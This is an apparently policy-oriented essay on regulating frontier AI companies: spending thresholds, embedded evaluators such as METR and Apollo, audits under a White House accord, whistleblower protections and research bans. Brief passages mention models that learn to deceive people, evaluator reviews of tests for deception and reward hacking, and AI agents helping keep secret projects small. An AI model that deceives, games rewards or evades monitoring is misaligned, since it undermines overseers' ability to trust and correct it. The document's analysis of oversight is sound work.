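Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold. California's SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a financial one, applying its stricter duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

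Ball and Ramakrishnan take the idea from finance. A drug's risks rarely change after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A safe bank product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, which is why much financial regulation applies to the institution. They think AI companies are more like banks, because the safety of a widely used model depends on constant monitoring by the company that runs it.

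This approach also makes it less important whether a changed model counts as a new one. A company would report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between these reports, it would also report big decisions, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

Compute thresholds can miss important models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also fell below 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet Anthropic would easily exceed the spending trigger, since it had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments alone.

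Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject dangerous abilities as a trigger for now, because a company could stay outside the law by not looking for them. They add that some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or a company might combine a capable agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that knows a lot.

They expect rules on use to be even more burdensome. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required many businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Read literally, it could have applied to an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also couldn't do much about a model that had learned during training to deceive people.

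These arguments are about whom to regulate and leave open what to require. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention options ranging from regular disclosure to continuous inspection like that of nuclear plants, and say they may disagree with each other about the details.

### A small firm and a state laboratory

A spending trigger can miss a small company that finds a much more efficient way to train models. Suppose a firm spends $80 million a year, nearly all of it on compute, and finds a training method 20 times as efficient as its rivals'. It could match a $1.6 billion programme, but the law would not cover it until it planned to spend $1 billion. A compute threshold might miss the firm for the same reason. A capability test could catch it, but only if someone knew to test its model.

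Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They suggest that a second set of company rules could cover a few such developers, but admit they have no very good answer if there are many. In that case, they would still invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

A small firm would probably need more money to test its method on a large model. It might raise the money and cross the $1 billion threshold, or sell the method to a company that the law already covers. A large company could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. But courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and the split would be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

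State laboratories are harder to regulate. An American statute can't bind a foreign military project, and it is unclear whether the sample wording, "an individual or entity", covers an American government agency. Even if it did, the government would be inspecting itself. A state can also keep a budget secret or spread it across ministries, so its chips and electricity use would be better evidence than its accounts. Limiting state projects would require an agreement between governments.

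### Evaluators inside the companies

A company's spending doesn't show how carefully it works, so regulators also need information from inside the company. METR tried a company-wide review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the review to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was releasing anything. The participants decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

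Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to go further and let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators should be able to watch models being trained, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

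Publication was difficult to negotiate. People who spoke to Reuters said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. OpenAI announced arrangements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are among the clearest, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of them.

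| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and access | Six people, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information whose release is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property |
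| Power over the report | No veto over findings, but narrow redactions that METR may question in public | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

A company can hide a lot even with a narrow power to redact, as METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace showed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

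OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

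The assessors also do very different work. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

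Time may limit evaluators as much as access does. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

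In both programmes the company chooses its evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest but does not settle who pays them. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The investment could provide many more trained evaluators, but it also gives Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

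### Audits under the White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September extends outside review to more of the industry. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business. Crowell & Moring lists four layers of oversight: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from both.

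On 3 December the White House announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will put the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

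The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until then, an auditor can report what a company does but has no agreed minimum to compare it with. Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor, but they will learn little from this about the quality of the audit.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It has no legal force. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, compares the accord with the agreements that CFIUS negotiates. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will"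 only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

Even those meetings carry a legal risk, because plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute could require audits without competitors having to agree among themselves. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California has passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors.

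### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Auditors may not know which records to ask for unless employees tell them. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer cannot retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Those recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR may have less protection.

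A dispute at OpenAI shows why this gap matters. On 9 October the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. It said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. All three dispute this. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak told the Associated Press that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI told the AP that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

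Both accounts could be partly right. A message to METR might be a normal part of a safety researcher's work and still contain something company policy forbids. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy, and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from contacting evaluators. Balesni, who is a party to the dispute, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

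The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo a month later make the permitted route clearer but narrower. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

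These rules protect trade secrets and reassure approved staff that they may talk. But employees who aren't approved can't complain confidentially about management. A confidential channel to a public authority would be safer, especially if the law required the company to preserve the relevant records and prove that any later dismissal had another cause.

### What outsiders could confirm about two delays

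Both companies have voluntarily held back training. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic later postponed its next pre-training run from November to January. The table shows how much of this an outsider could check with the data-centre monitoring methods described earlier.

| Claim | Evidence from outside | Evidence from inside |
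|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training in September | A change in the power pattern, if someone had a meter at the right site | Job schedules and cluster logs |
| OpenAI used the pause for safety work | None | Staff assignments, code changes and interviews |
| Anthropic postponed its pre-training run | Very little, since the run had not begun | Plans from before and after the decision |
| Anthropic postponed the run for safety reasons | None | Internal messages and minutes |

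OpenAI had no embedded assessors in September, so nobody could check its pause from inside as it happened. Anthropic had admitted METR by mid-October. METR's staff could have compared the new timetable with earlier plans if their access covered those documents.

An announcement that a training run has been postponed can be true but misleading, because the chips reserved for the run can do other work. If Anthropic had reserved 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could provide 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks. That is several times the compute used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic could use this capacity to serve customers or to do reinforcement learning on an existing model, and in either case it would have postponed pre-training as announced.

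Competitors face the same uncertainty. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company that can't tell whether its rivals have slowed down has less reason to slow down itself. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming a short list of facts, such as when a run stopped and how the chips were used next, without publishing the methods used in the run.

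### Restricting research

Research is the hardest control point to observe, since a researcher may need only a notebook or a single computer. Scher and colleagues still include it in their draft treaty because better algorithms can substitute for compute and so weaken a limit on training.

The draft would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. A better way to train a model over slow internet connections could fall into the second group, because it would help small hidden sites work together. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, although the restrictions would cover some machine-learning research and might later expand.

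Regulation of companies, researchers and research would rely largely on legal prohibitions, with interviews and whistleblowers among the main checks on compliance. These checks are weakest against small projects. If each participant independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project, one with 100 people would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure, but one with ten people would have only an 18 per cent chance. AI agents could make secret projects smaller by doing work that used to need a large staff. Inspectors can read an agent's logs if they survive, but an agent is less likely than a person to become a whistleblower.

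Hardware checks would miss many early experiments. Training a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 could do this in five minutes at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* drew some of its findings from models this small. But a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one, and the treaty's compute limits would stop researchers from finding out. Restricting chips would therefore slow research somewhat even if nobody enforced the research ban.

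The ban would also be hard to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers could describe dangerous algorithms in advance, and warn that trying to do so might reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. Much of the research also has harmless uses. For example, a technique that halves the cost of training a frontier model might do the same for a hospital's diagnostic system. A list of permitted techniques would help inspectors at monitored sites, but it wouldn't help them police theoretical work done on a whiteboard.

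Scientists have accepted limits on research before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had agreed on safety rules. The halt covered only experiments, and restricting ideas has proved harder. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A ban on AI research would cover a larger and more international field than either of these restrictions, and would stop scientists from checking each other's claims, including claims about safety.

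To enforce such a ban, officials would need to question scientists, examine unpublished work and decide which subjects were too dangerous to study. A government could abuse those powers to target critics or a company it disliked, and secrecy would make the abuse hard to prove. The Center for American Progress has raised a similar concern about the unpublished federal framework for reviewing frontier models, which gives officials much less power than a research ban would.

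Scher and colleagues accept some risk of authoritarianism here, as they do with their chip controls, because they consider the present course more dangerous. Someone who expects slower progress, or thinks safety research will keep up, has much less reason to accept limits on scientific freedom.

A government could start by regulating large companies and not universities. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have this regulation cover how companies handle algorithmic secrets, so a regulator could require the largest developers to protect their most efficient training methods from theft. An auditor could check who had access to the code and whether the company had vetted them. This would slow the spread of new methods to other developers, but the companies that discovered them could still use them to build more capable models.
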